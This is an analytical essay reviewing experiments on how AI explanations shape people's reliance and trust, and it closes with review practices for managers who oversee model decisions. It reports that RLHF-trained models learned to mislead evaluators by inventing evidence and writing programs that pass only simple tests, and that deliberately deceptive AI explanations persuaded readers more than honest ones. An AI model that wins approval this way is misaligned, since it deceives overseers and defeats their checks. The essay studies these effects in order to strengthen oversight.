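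The wording of an explanation can convey some of the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that writes "I am not sure" when its internal probability is low and "I am sure" when it is high, by keeping only the ratings people had given when the wording matched the probability. People's confidence then followed the models' accuracy more closely, but their answers did not improve. They seldom had a better answer than the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who changed the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

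Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 participants to judge whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Each participant saw 20 cases with a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The extremely persuasive style produced a smaller increase, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ detectably between any of the versions.

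Extra reliance can leave accuracy almost unchanged even if it is spread evenly across right and wrong predictions. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so each extra percentage point of reliance on its right predictions adds 0.7 points to a person's accuracy, and each extra point on its wrong predictions subtracts 0.3. If explanations raised both by 5 points, accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests a more worrying reason, which is that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

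However, that analysis scores predictions by their outcomes, so anyone who followed a sensible prediction that turned out wrong would seem to have relied too much on the AI. The study is therefore better evidence about accuracy than about whether explanations lead people to accept bad decisions.

An explanation can also make a false answer more persuasive than a true one. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, from 1 to 5. After each rating, they saw a verdict from an older model, GPT-3, and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Wrong verdicts with explanations changed people's beliefs about headlines more than wrong verdicts alone, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest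 ones. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. An explanation was less persuasive when its conclusion did not follow from its reasons.

Some of the advantage of false explanations may come from the rating scale. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation but down by 3 after a deceptive one. The researchers also selected the explanations for quality, so the false ones were polished falsehoods rather than typical mistakes. At least one label is also doubtful, because the paper's example of a deceptive explanation says that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, which is true. If other trivia items had the same fault, some people who seemed deceived had learned something true.

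### Training that rewards approval

Developers can unintentionally make this problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to imitate people's ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, applied this method to two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten for each program.

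After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the share that were correct hardly changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read.

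The programming result came from how the model was rewarded. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to pass them with programs that failed harder tests. The time limits also contributed, since evaluators with a whole afternoon would have caught more of the errors.

Both models are far behind current ones, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest. But the same incentive exists whenever people reward work they do not have time to check. Kim and colleagues argued a year later that people's preference for detailed answers probably explains why chatbots now give explanations without being asked. Experiments on how those explanations affect readers have since given mixed results.

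### Explanations that readers can check

The best result for explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Each of four groups of 20 students received different help.

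| What came with the AI's answer | Students' accuracy | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| An explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the AI's own explanations were right 24 percentage points more often than those who saw only its answers. About 16 of those points came from accepting more of the right answers (less underreliance), and the other 8 from correcting more of the wrong ones (less overreliance). This was the only group more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time, but these students still failed to correct 52.5% of its mistakes.

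The study is small. It also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much the wrong answers harmed students who would have done well alone. The evidence on correcting mistakes is less reliable than the evidence on accuracy. The paper reports identical values for the test statistic on both measures, so one may be a copying error.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation or a map of the image regions that influenced the AI left their accuracy at 48.8% but made them more confident. In another experiment, with 100 students, those who read written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%. The difference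 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written problem, while a puzzle requires the reader to translate words back into shapes. They also note that the two tasks used different models and that the explanations may have differed in quality.

Another likely factor is whether readers have enough information to check the explanation. A logic question includes all its premises, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. In the student predictions, a model might cite the parents' education as a reason to expect a pass. A participant could confirm that the parents had finished school, but the case file did not show how much this mattered or what else had affected the student. The participant might therefore have no way to find a mistake, even if everything in the explanation was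 accurate.

The model's explanation for the weekend plan could be of either kind. If the explanation is that the company has 6,000 gigabytes of records and can copy 200 gigabytes an hour, the manager can check both figures and work out that copying will take 30 of the 48 available hours. If the explanation is that the team is experienced and such moves usually go well, the manager has nothing to check unless the model also provides a record of earlier moves.

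A convincing explanation is stronger evidence that a decision is right if the reader has checked it. In the earlier example, 80% of wrong decisions came with a convincing explanation. If the reader's checks expose half of these explanations without casting doubt on any right decision, only 40% of wrong decisions still have a convincing explanation. An explanation that passes the checks then raises the probability that the decision is right from 70% to 63/(63 + 12), or 84%, compared with 72% without checking.

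What someone asks the model to explain also matters. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write reasons for predictions made by a much simpler program. Because GPT-4 had not made the predictions, its reasons could not be a faithful account of them. The researchers also asked it how each fact supported the prediction, so it would give reasons for wrong predictions as readily as for right ones. Showing people all of these reasons, or one at a time, did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers then used an algorithm that had learned how people respond to such reasons, and showed only those most likely to lead to a good decision. This raised accuracy and reduced overreliance.

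### Keeping the evidence within reach

People check more when checking is easy. In the experiment with the fictitious Theta, participants followed a link in only about a quarter of the cases that offered one, and 189 of the 308 never followed one. When the AI was wrong, those who followed a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

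In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen, one click away. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents it had used. They could accept the verdict or say the claim needed more research. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

In these conditions, explanations had no significant effect on reliance. Without an explanation, people accepted 72.8% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.5% of its wrong ones. With an explanation of the verdict, they accepted 76.1% and 39.5%, and with an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, they accepted 71.4% and 32.1%. The option of doing more research probably also helped people avoid mistakes. The experiment didn't penalize them for choosing it, whereas a company that postpones a decision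 may lose time or money.

Participants who received explanations read less of the evidence. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% opened all of it, compared with 83% of those without one. This saved effort without a measurable loss here, but it could matter more when an explanation leaves out the document that contradicts it. Warren and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, so they were both more inclined to believe a wrong verdict and less likely to look for evidence against it.

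### Adjusting explanations to a person's trust

The same explanation may help someone when they trust a system too little and harm them when they trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

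Doctors' trust in the AI after one problem predicted how much they relied on it for the next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI explain its answer only when a person's trust was 4 or below. In those cases, the explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. Explaining every answer did not bring similar gains, and it made the doctors less accurate. People had to wait 15 seconds before answering whenever an explanation appeared. The wait may have contributed to the gains, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the group that always received explanations had the same wait.

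When people's trust was high, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Making people pause for 10 seconds before they accepted the advice also helped. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was thinking did not help.

In the database case, such a system would show a sceptical manager why the weekend plan should work, and show a trusting manager that the plan has no rollback if the copy fails. It would first need an estimate of the manager's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people directly how much they trusted the AI, because they could not estimate this well enough from behaviour alone. Their participants also learned the right answer within seconds, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's performance. A manager who approves a few large plans a year gets much less feedback.

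### Explaining a past failure

In all of these experiments, the reader can still reject the recommendation being explained. A post-mortem explains a decision that has already failed. It can help the company repair the damage, but the manager may also take it as a sign that the model will choose better next time.

A good post-mortem is weaker evidence that a model has improved if models that have not improved often write good ones too. Suppose half of all models learn from a failure and then make the right decision 85% of the time, while the others stay at 70%. Before reading a model's post-mortem, a manager should expect its next decision to be right 77.5% of the time. If 90% of the models that learn write a good post-mortem, and 80% of the others do too, reading a good one should raise that expectation to only 77.9%.

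Research on trust repair studies how people respond after a system fails them, and much of it uses robots. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people delivered medicine in a simulated hospital. For each of 60 deliveries, they could send a robot alone or steer it by hand. The success rate of robots sent alone stayed at 75%. After each failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it was at fault. The researchers used 16 people's choices to estimate how each message affected trust, which they treated as either high or low.

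| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial | 88% | 0% |

Long explanations worked best for restoring lost trust, and denials for preventing its loss. But the scoring rules imply that people should not have trusted the robots at all. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so sending a robot earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average. Steering by hand always earned 30. A robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending, unless the person highly valued the effort it saved.

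People with high trust nevertheless sent the robot in 91% to 100% of cases, while those with low trust did so about half the time. Any message that preserved or restored trust therefore tended to lower people's scores. One of the long explanations said that a dirty camera had caused the error and that staff had cleaned it, so the problem would not recur, but the success rate stayed at 75%.

This is close to the worry about post-mortems, because a detailed account of a failure led some people to rely again on a system that had not improved. But the evidence is limited, with estimates from only 16 people. Every failure also came with a message, so the study cannot show whether a long explanation restored more trust than no message would have.

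Restoring trust can also be the right result. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner that refused a request for help halfway through. The robot told half of the players only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building, which was true in the game. Average trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end it had recovered to 7.9 among players given the explanation and 6.2 among the rest.

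The robot had made a defensible choice, and players learned from the explanation something they could not see from where they were. The camera story gave no accurate information about the next delivery. Webb and colleagues cite a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. That would make sense if some of the systems studied deserved renewed trust and others did not.

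None of these experiments tests whether a language model's good post-mortem inflates people's trust in its next decision. A direct test would show people a failed recommendation, followed by either a sound post-mortem, a bare statement of what went wrong, or nothing. Everyone would then see the same new recommendations, some good and some bad. The post-mortem would have inflated trust if it made people accept more of the bad recommendations without accepting correspondingly more of the good ones.

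The test should also vary whether the model receives its own post-mortem before it decides again. A fresh session normally starts without it, so a lesson about rehearsals won't affect the next plan unless someone supplies it. In the forecasting system that stored lessons from resolved questions, those lessons improved later forecasts. A manager has more reason to trust the next decision if the lesson is in the model's instructions, and even more if the model has since done well on similar cases.

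### Practices for people who oversee models

The evidence supports recording each recommendation before anyone knows the result. The record should include the options the model considered, its estimate of the risk, the costs it assumed and the evidence it used. Once there are enough records, the company can compare the estimates with what happened, which it could not do from post-mortems alone, however well written. If a model puts the risk at 10% for each of 50 separate moves, about five should fail. If twelve fail, the estimates are almost certainly too low, because independent 10% risks would produce twelve or more failures only about 0.3% of the time.

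Reviewers should judge decisions without knowing how they turned out, since outcome bias affects even people who try to ignore the result. One person can prepare the files from documents that existed when each decision was made, and others can judge them. The files should include successes as well as failures, because reviewers who see only failures already know the outcome. At least two people should judge each decision separately, since even the clinical raters who scored the harm in medical decisions agreed only a little more than chance would predict.

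The order in which reviewers see things may matter too. Warren and colleagues found that people read the evidence less, which is a reason to show it before the model's explanation. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest placing sources above the explanation. Reviewers can also write down their own choice first, as the doctors did, so that it's possible to see when the model changed their minds and whether the change was for the better.

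Companies should score explanations and decisions separately. In a single overall rating, a clear explanation can make up for a poor choice, and training on such ratings would reward the model for winning approval, as Wen and colleagues found. Cohen and colleagues recommend reporting people's responses to right and wrong AI outputs separately, which requires cases where the right answer is known.

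A company could create such cases by including plans with known flaws in a practice review for managers. If managers approve 18 of 20 sound plans and 12 of 20 flawed ones, their approval rates are 90% and 60%. The 60% figure is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Using 100 flawed plans would reduce the standard error to about 5 points. The company could repeat the exercise whenever it changes models. If a new model's explanations raise approval of flawed plans from 60% to 80% and leave approval of sound plans at 90%, managers have become worse at telling the two apart, even if they rate the explanations highly.
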